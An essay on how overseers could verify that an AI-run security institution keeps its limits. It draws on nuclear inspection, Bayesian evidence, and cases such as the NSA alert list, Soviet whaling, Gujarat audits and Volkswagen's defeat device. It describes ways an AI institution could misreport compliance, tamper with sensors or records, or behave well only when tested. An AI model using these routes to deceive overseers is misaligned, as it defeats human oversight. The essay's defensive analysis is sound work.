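# Checking whether an AI security institution keeps its limits without relying on its own reports

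## Why is an institution's own report weak evidence that it kept the rules?

Verification means finding out whether a party has kept a rule that binds it. Arms inspectors do this when they count missiles at a base, and auditors do it when they write to a company's bank instead of relying on the company's ledger. An AI security institution is a body, operated largely by AI systems, that enforces a security rule, such as a ban on a class of weapon, with powers of surveillance or force. Its founders would presumably set it a few limits that it must never cross. Its overseers, meaning the people entitled to know whether it kept those limits and the human bodies that act for them, would need a way to check. The institution's own reports are weak evidence because an institution that runs the cameras, keeps the logs and writes the summary can report that it kept its limits whether or not it did.

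### Proposals for AI-run enforcement

Nobody has built an AI security institution. The idea comes mostly from writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed goal, such as a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, for millions of years. The paper says little about how likely this is.

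Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Will MacAskill for a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out the design in four steps. A dominant power trains an AGI to understand a constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. The dominant power gives the AGI the means to do so, which could include command of military and police AIs and surveillance of anyone trying to build disloyal ones. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that fix a model's behaviour, in several places. From time to time, it reloads the original AGI to check that the systems doing the daily work still have their original goals. A later Forethought note, *AGI and World Government* (2026), adds that something like this could come about without anyone planning it, because the first project to build AGI could grow into a de facto world government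 if AI progress is fast enough.

Nearly all the checks in these designs happen inside the institution. In *AGI and Lock-in*, the institution resets its AI systems to a tested state, has less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and puts hard questions to many copies and takes a majority vote. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a proposal for a superhuman AI whose main job is to keep the peace between states, suggests that a separate AI system could verify whether planned actions fall within the watchman's remit. These checks may well be good ways to prevent drift, but outsiders learn the results only if the institution passes them on, so they are still relying on the institution's reports about itself.

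A few proposals include checks that don't rely on the institution's own reports. MacAskill notes that two countries sharing an AI-enforced treaty, with AGI as the enforcer, would need a verifiable agreement that all their military and police AIs were loyal to it, and thinks that future methods for reading a model's goals from its weights could make this possible in principle. The night-watchman proposal would let the major powers confirm that nobody had planted a hidden trigger during training. Both check the institution's design rather than its later conduct, and both are hard to carry out. In a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman judged it very difficult, with the techniques of the time, to be sure that an AI from another company or country had the loyalties its makers claimed. The night-watchman proposal also has a fallback closer to ordinary arms control,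 in which an American and a Chinese system would each oversee the other's side.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) make verification central to their draft treaty but concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. Partial versions of an AI-run enforcer may arrive sooner, and without a treaty. In *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, Forethought expects governments to use frontier AI in their armed forces, intelligence services and police, where legislatures often lack the access and capacity to check them.

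### Limits, declarations and omissions

Suppose an institution enforces a weapons ban and may keep no more than 500 armed drones for the purpose. That limit is a bright line, meaning that whether the institution crossed it is a question of fact, not judgement, and can be settled by counting the drones. "Use no more force than necessary" is not a bright line, because two people who agree on every fact of an incident can still disagree about whether the institution obeyed. But an institution that keeps to a bright line could still do a great deal of harm, for example with 499 drones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that confirming compliance with a technical rule leaves open whether the rule serves the policy behind it.

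Suppose the institution states that it has 480 drones at four depots. This is a declaration, a statement by the watched institution about its own holdings or conduct. A declaration is correct if its contents are true, and complete if it leaves nothing out, and it can fail on either count. Overseers could visit all four depots, count 480 drones and confirm that the declaration is correct, yet miss another 100 at a fifth depot that put the institution 80 over its limit.

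The distinction comes from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not turn civil nuclear material into bombs. In a report to its governors, the IAEA (2013) says it has both a right and an obligation to verify that those states' declarations are correct and complete. Rockwood (2022) recounts in *IAEA Safeguards* that the drafters of the standard agreement rejected one state's proposal to limit inspection to material that the inspected state had reported. Had they accepted it, each state would have chosen what the inspectors could check. Even so, inspectors mainly checked declared material for two decades, until the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991.

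Checking that a declaration is complete is harder than checking that it is correct, because inspectors have to look beyond the places it lists. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that the IAEA has no comprehensive, independent process for reliably finding undeclared facilities. Undeclared activity can also happen at declared sites, and the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) lists detecting undeclared production at a declared facility separately from detecting undeclared material anywhere in the state. Baker and colleagues apply the same structure to AI. Verifiers first test what a party has declared about its use of AI chips, and then have to rule out both unaccounted use of known data centres and the existence of hidden ones.

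### How much a "compliant" report can count for

Evidence supports a claim only to the extent that it is more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. The ratio of these two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio. Taroni, Garbolino and colleagues (2021) defend it in *The Bayes' factor* as the best measure of the value of evidence in court. If the ratio is 1, the evidence supports neither conclusion. So overseers judging a "compliant" report need to ask how often an institution that had broken the rules would send the same report.

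Suppose that 100 of 1,000 institutions have crossed a bright line, so the overseers of any one of them start from a 10% chance of violation. Of the institutions that complied, 99% report "compliant" and the rest report a breach by mistake. Of those that violated, 95% also report "compliant", because they are hiding the breach or have not noticed it. That makes 891 clean reports from compliers and 95 from violators, so a clean report lowers the chance of violation only from 10% to about 9.6% (95 out of 986).

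If the overseers have a sensor that someone else owns and runs, and it stays silent for 855 of the 900 compliers (95%) and 20 of the 100 violators (20%), then the chance of violation after silence is 20 in 875, or about 2.3%.

The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

odds of violation afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence under violation ÷ chance of the evidence under compliance)

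The odds start at 1 to 9. The clean report multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.96, and the silent sensor multiplies them by 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21. The same rule covers bad news:

| What the overseers receive | Chance under compliance | Chance under violation | Chance of violation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of compliance | 99% | 95% | 9.6% |
| Report admitting a breach | 1% | 5% | 36% |
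| Silence from the outside sensor | 95% | 20% | 2.3% |
| Alarm from the outside sensor | 5% | 80% | 64% |

An admission of a breach shifts the overseers' view much more than a denial does, but they will rarely get an admission. A clean report is weak evidence even though reports are accurate for 89.6% of the 1,000 institutions. Because 90% of the institutions comply, labelling every one "compliant" would be accurate 90% of the time. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that self-reporting works when most institutions comply anyway.

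A series of clean reports is probably not much stronger evidence than one, because the reports would not be statistically independent. Whatever led the institution to hide or miss a breach in January will probably still be there in February, in which case the second report adds almost nothing. If the reports were independent, 38 clean ones would be as strong evidence as a single sensor that detected no breach.

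This conclusion depends on the 95% figure. Somebody who believes that the institution is very candid would use a much lower figure, and if it is low enough, the clean report becomes good evidence. That belief might be true, but the overseers need some ground for it, and the institution's assurances of candour have the same weakness as its assurances of compliance. One reason to expect the true figure to be high is that cheating is most attractive where it is likely to go undetected. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017), which models an arms-control inspection mathematically, allows for an inspector who thinks that the inspected state would present a fake object only if it was extremely likely to pass the test.

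Even the outside sensor leaves a 2.3% chance of violation. Some remaining uncertainty is normal. According to the IAEA glossary, absolute assurance is impossible, and the aim is "credible assurances".

### Four links between an event and a finding

The sensor's result was credible because the institution had no part in producing it. Independent observation means evidence that the watched institution cannot produce, alter, withhold or interpret for the overseers. Each of these actions corresponds to a different step between an event and a finding about it: what the instrument senses, who holds the record, who transmits it and who interprets it.

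If a camera counts drones at a depot, the institution can falsify the count without touching the camera, by flying drones out beforehand or parking dummies in their place. The IAEA glossary lists similar ways to deceive nuclear inspectors, such as replacing missing fuel assemblies with dummies or borrowing material from another facility during an inspection. Even if the scene is genuine, the institution may hold the record and edit it. The glossary also lists ways to falsify records, such as overstating what left a plant or understating what came in.

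An institution that sends the footage to its overseers can leave out an hour that would embarrass it, but overseers who expect a picture every minute will notice the gap. If the institution fills the gap with older footage, they may not notice unless something in the data ties each picture to the time it was taken.

Whoever interprets the data can distort a finding without changing the data. The Open University describes an English criminal case, R v T, in which footprints at the scene showed damage that did not match the defendant's trainers. That should have counted in the defendant's favour, with a likelihood ratio below 1. The expert put it at exactly 1, which treated the mismatch as neutral, and the Court of Appeal later overturned the conviction. Overseers of an AI institution would face the same risk, since no human staff could watch all the footage from thousands of cameras. If the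 institution's own software summarises the footage as "no anomalies", the overseers are again relying on the institution's own report.

An institution that controls one link can undo honest work at all the others. If it holds the outside sensor's records and deletes nine out of ten true alarms, the sensor still works as well as before, but overseers see no alarm in 92% of violations instead of 20%. The chance of a violation when they see no alarm is then 9.7%, slightly higher than after the institution's own report.

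Specialists who model evidence keep such links separate for this reason. For forensic work, Taroni, Garbolino and Bozza (2024) use separate terms for the truth of the matter, the error rates of the analytical method and the capacity to report its result correctly. The arms-control model in *Constrained Bayesian Networks* also has separate quantities for a measuring device's ordinary error rate and the chance that the inspected state has tampered with it, since a device that is very accurate in the laboratory can still be tampered with.

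### Honest mistakes

The calculation doesn't depend on whether the institution means to deceive. An institution that sincerely fails to notice 95% of its breaches issues the same misleading reports as one that notices them all and conceals 95%. Madsen, Connor Desai and colleagues, in *Can a Bayes' Net approach capture intuitive use of sequential testimonies*, treat a witness's trustworthiness and access to accurate information as independent, and found that a model along these lines fitted people's judgements of guilt well. An honest witness without accurate information provides little evidence. In the running example, a clean report from an institution that never lies but catches only half its own breaches would lower the chance of violation to 5.3%, compared with 9.6% when 95% of breaches go unreported. That is still more than twice the chance that remains after a clean reading from the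 outside sensor.

Honest error may well be more common than deliberate falsification. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman drew a comparison with science, where he estimated that selective analysis and biased reporting are more than ten times as common as outright fraud. Most scientists behind unreliable results chose the presentation that suited them, perhaps without much thought, rather than making up their data.

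An AI institution could break its rules while sincerely reporting that it had kept them. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that the concepts used to define an AI system's goals could shift as the system learns. If its concept of an armed drone came to exclude drones in storage, it could keep 600, more than its limit allowed, and report compliance in good faith. Asking a second copy of the system to check would not help if both copies had learned the same concept. Engineers call it common-mode failure when one cause disables several supposedly separate checks. The majority votes described in *AGI and Lock-in* are a remedy for drift that is effectively random, so they would not correct a misconception the copies share. Greater AI ability might make this problem better or worse, but even ordinary software would have it.

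### What a declaration is still good for

Inspectors still ask for declarations, and usually begin with them, because a declaration gives them a definite claim to test. The IAEA, for example, has historically started its work in a country when the state's initial report arrived, and first checked whether the report was correct.

If an institution may keep up to 500 armed drones wherever it likes, an overseer who photographs twelve of them at a remote airfield learns very little. But if the institution has declared that all its drones are at four depots elsewhere, the same photograph shows that the declaration is false, and nobody has to count the whole fleet. Where the rules require the institution to declare everything, the omission is itself a breach, as Rockwood explains for nuclear material. Overseers should therefore want declarations that give numbers, places and dates, because they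 can't check a bare statement of compliance in this way.

Declarations also matter because outsiders probably can't check an institution entirely without its help. The IAEA concluded that it could not effectively check whether a state's declarations were complete without a high level of cooperation from that state.

Over time, outside checks could make the institution's reports stronger evidence. If independent observers have found twenty breaches over the years, and the institution had already reported eighteen of them, the overseers have some reason to think that a violator's report would read "compliant" only 10% of the time. A clean report would then lower the chance of violation from 10% to 1.1%, a lower figure than the sensor gave. But the record covers only the kinds of breach that outsiders were able to find. An institution that could predict which kinds they would find might admit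 those and hide the rest.

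## What happened when the watched body supplied the figures?

No AI security institution exists, so nobody can measure how often one would misreport its conduct. But other watched bodies have supplied their own compliance figures for decades, and in some cases somebody later obtained better ones. A US intelligence agency, the Soviet whaling industry, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, Chinese cities and a German carmaker all gave their overseers misleading information, though for different reasons.

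### The NSA's alert list

From May 2006, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, received records of Americans' phone calls in bulk every day. The records showed the phone numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and normally hears only the government's side, authorized this. Nearly all the records concerned people who were not under investigation, so the court allowed the NSA to search them only with phone numbers for which it could state facts supporting a reasonable suspicion of a link to particular terrorist groups.

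This was close to a bright-line rule, because whether the NSA had found reasonable suspicion before it used a number is a question of fact, even though the finding itself takes judgement.

The NSA broke the rule every day for more than two and a half years. An automated process compared each day's incoming records with an "alert list" of numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), only 1,935 of the 17,835 identifiers on the list in January 2009 (about 11%) had met the standard.

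The court had asked for regular reports on how the NSA was applying the rule. The first, in August 2006, stated that the NSA had vetted every number on the list, and later reports repeated this until December 2008. An NSA lawyer had drafted the description and asked colleagues to make sure that it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected it. The December 2008 report also gave the wrong size for the list. It reported 27,090 identifiers, but the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009) explains that this figure came from a different table, which recorded the numbers that had passed vetting.

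The NSA said that some of its staff had interpreted the court's restriction on "archived data" as covering only data in certain databases. Judge Reggie Walton, who wrote the order, replied that this "strains credulity". The NSA decided when and where to archive the records, so under that interpretation it could choose when the restriction applied.

The court learned of the breach only after lawyers from the Justice Department, which represents the government before the court, attended a briefing at the NSA on 9 January 2009 and heard how the list worked. They emailed the agency the same day to ask whether they had understood correctly. The NSA largely confirmed it on 14 January, and the court received a notice the next day. Years of written reports had not revealed the breach, which came out within a week of lawyers from outside the agency talking to the people who ran the system.

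More breaches came to light around the same time. The government had already told the court in October 2008 that 31 analysts had searched the records with 2,373 unvetted foreign numbers without realising they were searching them. The NSA changed its software to prevent this, but two analysts then used another 280 unvetted numbers. On 17 February 2009, the government told the court that the NSA's continuing review had found no improper searches beyond those already reported. The next day, NSA staff found that a second automated tool had been making improper searches since May 2006. Lawfare, a site on national security law, recounts that the government told the court about this tool on 26 February, in a filing that also disclosed that three more analysts had not known which data they were searching.

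The Justice Department argued that nobody had meant to deceive the court, and the order does not find otherwise. The NSA itself said that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. Walton concluded that nobody inside or outside the agency could say with adequate certainty whether it was complying. A large automated institution could easily end up in the same position. Its reports may all rely on one mistaken description, in which case later reports are no more reliable than the first. It may also admit some breaches without having found the others, since the NSA reported the 31 analysts while the alert list was still running.

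Walton's order barred the NSA from using the records for intelligence unless the court approved each number, except where lives were in immediate danger. However, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Primary Order* (2009), issued soon afterwards, left random spot checks and monitoring of the access logs to the NSA's own lawyers, whose office had drafted the inaccurate description.

In June 2013, President Obama defended government surveillance by saying that the court's judges were empowered to look over the government's shoulder. The ABA Journal's *Surveillance court chief says it must rely on government* reported this alongside a statement by Walton, by then the court's chief judge, that the court was "forced to rely upon the accuracy of the information that is provided" to it and could not investigate non-compliance. The court also could not easily check the government's claims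 that its violations were unintentional, according to The Japan Times' *Secret court's effectiveness dependent on U.S. government being honest, top judge admits* (2013).

Walton added that every court is in this position when it enforces its orders. That's partly true, but in an ordinary case the other side will often notice a breach and complain, whereas the people whose phone records the NSA searched had no way of knowing. An inspector with direct access to the agency's systems could have found the breach just by comparing the alert list with the table of vetted numbers.

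### Inspectors on Soviet whaling ships

The Soviet Union signed the 1946 whaling convention and then broke it in secret for about three decades. Under the convention, the International Whaling Commission (IWC) set limits on the species, sizes and numbers of whales that its members could kill, and members reported their own catches. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell (2016), in *Soviet Illegal Whaling*, drew on formerly secret industry reports and interviews with people who had worked in the fleets. They found that the Soviet Union had reported 185,778 whales from the Antarctic and killed at least 338,336. The gap varied a great deal by species:

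| Species (Antarctic) | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Minke | 17,079 | 49,905 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |

The Soviet Union reported more fin whales than it killed. Fleets could usually catch fin whales legally, so invented ones could account for the oil and meat from protected species. An overseer who compared the reported catch with the ships' products would therefore have missed some of the falsification. The national total also hides some of it, because the invented fin whales offset some of the whales that were killed but not reported.

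Each fleet carried a national inspector, as the IWC required, but the ministry in charge of whaling appointed him and paid both him and the whalers. Crews earned a 25% bonus for meeting the production target and 60% for beating it by a fifth, so an inspector who enforced the rules would have spent months at sea with people whose pay he was cutting. During the season, the inspector and an engineer "cleaned" the catch data every day or every week, deleting records of protected whales or changing them to show legal catches.

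In their secret report for 1967, the inspectors of the *Dalniy Vostok*, a North Pacific whaling fleet, wrote that their main task was to help fulfil the state plan, and also to reduce violations. That September, the fleet was behind on its target and killed 126 protected right whales off the island of Sakhalin. It killed 132 over the whole season, and only one led to a fine.

Some inspectors did try to do their job. In 1968, one of them cabled Moscow that his fleet was killing bowhead whales, another protected species, and asked the captain to leave the area. The captain carried on for two weeks before the ministry told him to stop.

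The inspectors knew about the fraud. Fleets generally kept accurate records for science and administration, but the state classified them as secret. The rules also required the fleets' research institutes to destroy the original record of each whale after a few months. A biologist, Dmitry Tormosov, secretly kept more than 57,000 of these records, which researchers later used to reconstruct the true catches. The outside world learned of the fraud in 1993, 45 years after it began, when Alexey Yablokov, an adviser to President Yeltsin, described it at a scientific conference.

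Other countries had suspected something for much of that time. Ivashchenko and Clapham recount in *Too Much Is Never Enough* that Soviet fleets returned two tags that scientists had fired into humpbacks, but reported finding one in a sperm whale and the other in a fin whale. Soviet figures on whale lengths and on catch per unit of effort were also very different from everyone else's, and a scientific committee left most of the Soviet data out of its analysis. Norway kept its accusations out of the IWC's meetings because it feared the Soviet Union would leave the convention.

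The IWC began to place international observers on factory ships in 1972, 17 years after Norway first proposed the scheme. Large-scale unrestricted whaling by the Soviet fleets stopped. The scheme's effect on reporting is harder to judge, and the best figures come from Japan, whose fleets had also been falsifying their catches. *Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2016) compares Japan's reports with Tormosov's records. Of the female sperm whales that one Soviet fleet killed in the southern hemisphere between 1960 and 1971, 2.8% reached the legal minimum length of 11.6 metres. Japan reported that 98.1% of its own reached the minimum, and that most measured between 11.6 and 12.0 metres. After 1971, the share Japan reported as reaching the minimum fell to 9.1%.

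The figures are good evidence that the earlier lengths were false, but they don't show how much of the large change was due to having observers aboard. The IWC also cut the minimum length to 9.2 metres in 1972, so crews had much less reason to exaggerate.

The new limit was partly a result of false reports. Soviet fleets had been recording undersized females as males. In the North Pacific in 1970–71, they caught more than 9,000 females but reported fewer than 1,800, and killed 5,700 males but reported 12,300 (NOAA Fisheries, 2014). The IWC concluded that whalers were killing too many males and lowered the limit to shift hunting towards females, even though females were the ones at risk. Overseers who use an institution's reports to revise its rules, as well as to check compliance, can be misled in the same way.

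The observers also missed illegal catches. The Soviet Union and Japan had agreed to place observers on each other's fleets. On one Soviet fleet, the crew killed three minke whales but recorded two larger ones. Officers sometimes invited the observer to a cabin for food and vodka while illegal whales were brought aboard, and some observers knew this was happening. Japan was buying Soviet whale meat at the time. *New data on Soviet catches of blue (Balaenoptera musculus) and right whales* documents 17 blue whales that Soviet whalers caught off Oregon and Washington between July and September 1972. The Soviet Union did not report any of them.

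An observer from another country isn't independent if that country gains from the violation or is committing the same one. This matters for plans to have two powers' AI systems oversee each other, like the fallback in the night-watchman proposal. Rivalry may make each side want to expose the other, but if both are breaking the same limit, each has a reason to keep quiet.

### Auditors in Gujarat

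The whaling records show that inspectors failed, but not what would have made them succeed. An experiment in Gujarat comes closer to showing that. Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who reports a violation risks losing a client.

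Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 factories, mostly textile plants, in 2009 and 2010. They left about half of them in the existing system. For the other 233 they made three changes:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
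- They sent technical staff to repeat the measurements after a random 20% of audit visits.

In the second year, they also paid more to the auditors whose readings were most accurate.

The researchers also took repeat measurements at factories in the existing system, so they could see how inaccurate its audits were. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with only 19% of the repeat measurements. Under the new arrangement, 39% of the auditors' readings fell in that band, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements. The audits had become much more accurate, though some auditors were probably still understating pollution.

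A research summary, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points overall, or 80%. That implies a drop from about 29% of readings to about 6%. Factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reductions came from the worst polluters, which the regulator had been most likely to punish.

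A randomised trial like this one is much stronger evidence than a story about one corrupt auditor. The auditors were qualified before the experiment and many did good work as consultants, so the false reports probably came from how the market worked, not a lack of skill. Audit prices also support this explanation. Factories in the existing system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors may not have taken the measurements at all.

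The experiment doesn't show which of the changes mattered most, because the same factories got all of them. The central fund also paid 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year, near the top of the market, so part of the improvement may have come from paying auditors enough to do the work. An overseer who copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller effect.

The researchers also tested whether more inspection would help by itself. They roughly doubled government inspections at a random half of the factories, from two a year to four. Inspectors found more violations, but in the preliminary analysis pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, a drop not statistically distinguishable from zero. Duflo and colleagues think this is because several steps still separated an inspection from any penalty.

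Something similar could happen with an AI security institution if it chose its own outside evaluators, paid them, or could decline to renew their contracts. Even if the evaluators were competent and sincere, their reports could drift towards findings that kept them in work.

### China's automatic air monitors

Local governments in China used to collect air pollution readings and send them to the central government, which judged local officials partly on the results. In the early 2010s, the central government tried to take people out of the reporting process by introducing automatic monitors that sent it their readings directly.

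Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the fact that the switch happened on different dates in different places. A city's air is unlikely to become much dirtier on the very day its monitoring changes, so if the readings jump that day, the earlier ones were probably too low. In 654 city-level comparisons, reported levels of PM10 (particles less than 10 micrometres across) rose by 35% straight after the switch and remained at the higher level. If the new readings were right, the old system had reported about 74% of the PM10 in the air.

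Some of the jump could be innocent, because a new instrument may read higher than an old one. But under-reporting was greater in poorer cities and cities with dirtier air, a pattern that a difference between instruments wouldn't obviously produce. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after the switch, which suggests that residents had relied on the old figures to decide how to protect themselves.

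Automation made it harder to alter a reading on its way to the central government, but officials could still tamper with the air that entered the instrument. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into a monitor's air intake, which lowered the readings. In 2018, a court convicted 16 people of interfering with six monitoring stations in Linfen about a hundred times in a year. These officials had lost control of the record, so they interfered at an earlier step between event and finding by changing what the instrument sensed.

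Contractors who clean, calibrate and repair the monitors have similar opportunities. A city that won them over could regain much of the control it lost when the readings became automatic, even if the central government owned every sensor. The 35% rise is good evidence about the old system, but local officials could still learn to manipulate the new one over time.

### Cars that kept the limit only under test

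Volkswagen's diesel cars met the US limit on nitrogen oxides in the regulators' official test, in which a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a set pattern of speeds. The cars' software, of a kind regulators call a defeat device, detected the test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. It turned the emission controls fully on during the test and turned them down afterwards. In normal driving, emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit, according to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency issued in September 2015.

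Better laboratory equipment would not have caught the defeat device. A car with the device was about as likely to pass as a clean one, so a pass gave regulators almost no evidence about emissions on the road. Unlike the false readings in Gujarat, Volkswagen's test readings were correct. The mistake was to assume that they described the car at other times.

The evidence that exposed it came from outsiders who were not looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads, using portable equipment. In the university's 2014 report, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard test when the researchers ran it in a California regulator's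 laboratory.

The BMW showed that a diesel car could broadly meet the limit on the road and that the portable equipment wasn't reading too high. Volkswagen still blamed technical faults and offered a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found they still emitted too much. In September 2015, about 16 months after the university's results came out, Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device. By then, regulators had held back approval for its next models.

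An AI security institution wouldn't need special software to keep its limits only during tests. It could move drones out of a depot before a scheduled visit, or restrict its surveillance during an annual review. Overseers could reduce this risk by taking some measurements during ordinary operation, when the institution can't tell that it is being tested. It is harder to know how far that is possible with a system that is good at noticing patterns than it was with a car.

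### How common is misreporting?

The NSA, Soviet whaling and Volkswagen cases are well known because somebody exposed them, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often watched bodies misreport. They leave out bodies that complied and said so, which makes misreporting look more common than it is. They also leave out bodies that cheated without being caught, which makes it look less common. We can't tell from these cases which omission has the larger effect.

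The same problem affects any estimate of the chance that a violator will report "compliant". All three bodies gave false assurances for years, but this doesn't show that the chance is close to 100%, because a body that broke a rule and admitted it within a month would probably not have caused a scandal or become a famous case. The three cases show that a violator can send clean reports for a long time, and can do so sincerely. They don't support any particular figure, including the 95% in the drone example.

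Gujarat and China are better evidence of how often watched bodies report false figures, because the researchers measured a whole group of factories or cities rather than starting from one that had been caught. About 29% of readings under Gujarat's old system were false reports of compliance, and China's cities under-reported substantially on average. But neither is typical of watched bodies. Before the Gujarat experiment began, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the existing audits were unreliable. False figures are likely to be more common where everybody already distrusts them, so it would be a mistake to apply the 29% to an AI institution.

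The exposed cases show how long misreporting can last. The NSA's alert list ran for more than two and a half years, Volkswagen sold cars with defeat devices in the United States for about six, and the Soviet Union hid its illegal whaling for 45. The bodies that received the reports never established the truth by reading them more carefully, though the whale scientists did see that the Soviet data looked wrong. The full account of Soviet whaling depended on people who had worked inside the industry and on one biologist who disobeyed an order to destroy records. An institution with a small staff would have few people who could do the same.

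## Which rules can be checked from outside?

The founders of an institution with few human insiders could partly compensate by choosing limits that outsiders can check. American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar choice in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced agreements in 1972 and 1979. Neither side let the other's inspectors into its missile bases, so each relied mainly on satellites and other remote sensors.

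### What SALT counted

The damage a nuclear missile can do depends on its warheads, but satellite images show the launcher, which is either a silo in the ground or a submarine with missile tubes. The 1972 SALT I agreement froze the number of launchers. It put no limit on warheads or bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. Lowenthal (1982), in *The START Proposal*, a study for the US Congress, attributes the choice of launchers partly to what the two sides could monitor.

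Limits on number were easier to check than limits on quality. In its *Principal Findings*, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1979) judged that the United States could monitor most of the second agreement's counting rules with high or high-moderate confidence. It called monitoring the limits on quality "a far more difficult task", though it expected to monitor most of them with at least moderate confidence. Analysts could count silos in a photograph, but to work out how heavy a payload a missile could carry, they had to intercept the radio signals it sent during a test flight (telemetry) and do complex calculations.

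### Counting rules

By the mid-1970s, some missiles carried several warheads that could each hit a different target, known as MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles). A closed silo looks the same from above whether the missile inside has one warhead or six. Iklé's 1976 *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* described 180 Soviet silos near Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, all of the type the US associated with the MIRVed SS-19. Intelligence indicated that some held an older missile, the SS-11, but there was no hard evidence of how many. The Soviets said most of the missiles there were not MIRVed.

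The negotiators replaced the question of what was in each silo with questions that each side could answer from outside. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), known as SALT II, did this in four steps:

1. If either side had ever flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed.
2. If a launcher had held or fired a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted as a MIRV launcher, apart from those for tests and training.
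3. Launchers that either side built or converted later had to show from the outside whether they were for MIRVed missiles.
4. Each side could then count the other's MIRV launchers and compare the total with the limit, which was 1,200 for missiles on land and at sea.

All the silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk therefore counted as MIRV launchers, whatever they held.

Lowenthal shows what would happen if negotiators used a similar rule to limit warheads, by assuming that each missile carried the largest number with which its owner had tested it:

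| Missile | Number of missiles | Warheads on each | Most warheads tested | Total carried | Total under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (US) | 550 | 3 | 7 | 1,650 | 3,850 |
| Poseidon (US) | 320 | 9–10 | 14 | 2,880–3,200 | 4,480 |
| SS-18 (Soviet) | 308 | 1, 8 or 10 | 14 | 2,108 | 4,312 |

A rule that is easy to check can encourage more of what it was meant to limit. One example is a rule that counts every missile as fully loaded. In 1982, President Reagan proposed a limit of 2,500 warheads on land-based missiles. Under this counting rule, the Minuteman III force alone would have exceeded the limit, even though it carried only 1,650 warheads. Lowenthal points out that each side would also have had a reason to load every missile to the maximum, since it would count as full anyway.

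The rule also had a loophole, because a side could test a new missile with few warheads and add more later. The 1991 START treaty (published online by Equipo Nizkor, a human rights group) partly closed it by setting a minimum warhead count for some new missiles. The minimum was 40% of the missile's payload divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested, rounded down. A missile with a 4,100 kg payload and a 200 kg warhead would count as carrying at least eight warheads (0.4 × 4,100 ÷ 200 = 8.2).

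Counting rules matter less if inspectors can look inside. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and count its warheads. Bombers still needed a counting rule because neither side normally kept nuclear weapons on board, so inspectors would have had none to count. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the parties arbitrarily counted each bomber as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20.

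### Observable differences

SALT II counted every aircraft of a heavy bomber type as a heavy bomber unless it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning features visible to the other side's remote sensors that indicated it could not do a bomber's job. The lack of a bomb bay would presumably have qualified, but not a painted stripe. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev bombers as tankers to refuel other aircraft, and it agreed to give them such features within six months of the treaty's entry into force, though the US never ratified the treaty.

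The standard was looser for telling bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles from others of the same model, because any visible difference was enough. The General Accounting Office's *Opportunities to Reduce the Cost of Some B-52 Modifications* (1982) explains that once the United States had converted one B-52 to carry cruise missiles, every B-52 would count as a carrier unless the converted ones looked different. The US Air Force therefore added "strakelets", small fairings where the front of the wing meets the fuselage, to the B-52Gs it converted. It also planned to spend $35 million adding them to all 96 B-52Hs. The auditors questioned this because the B-52H's engines were already visibly larger than the B-52G's, and suggested that a special marking might be enough.

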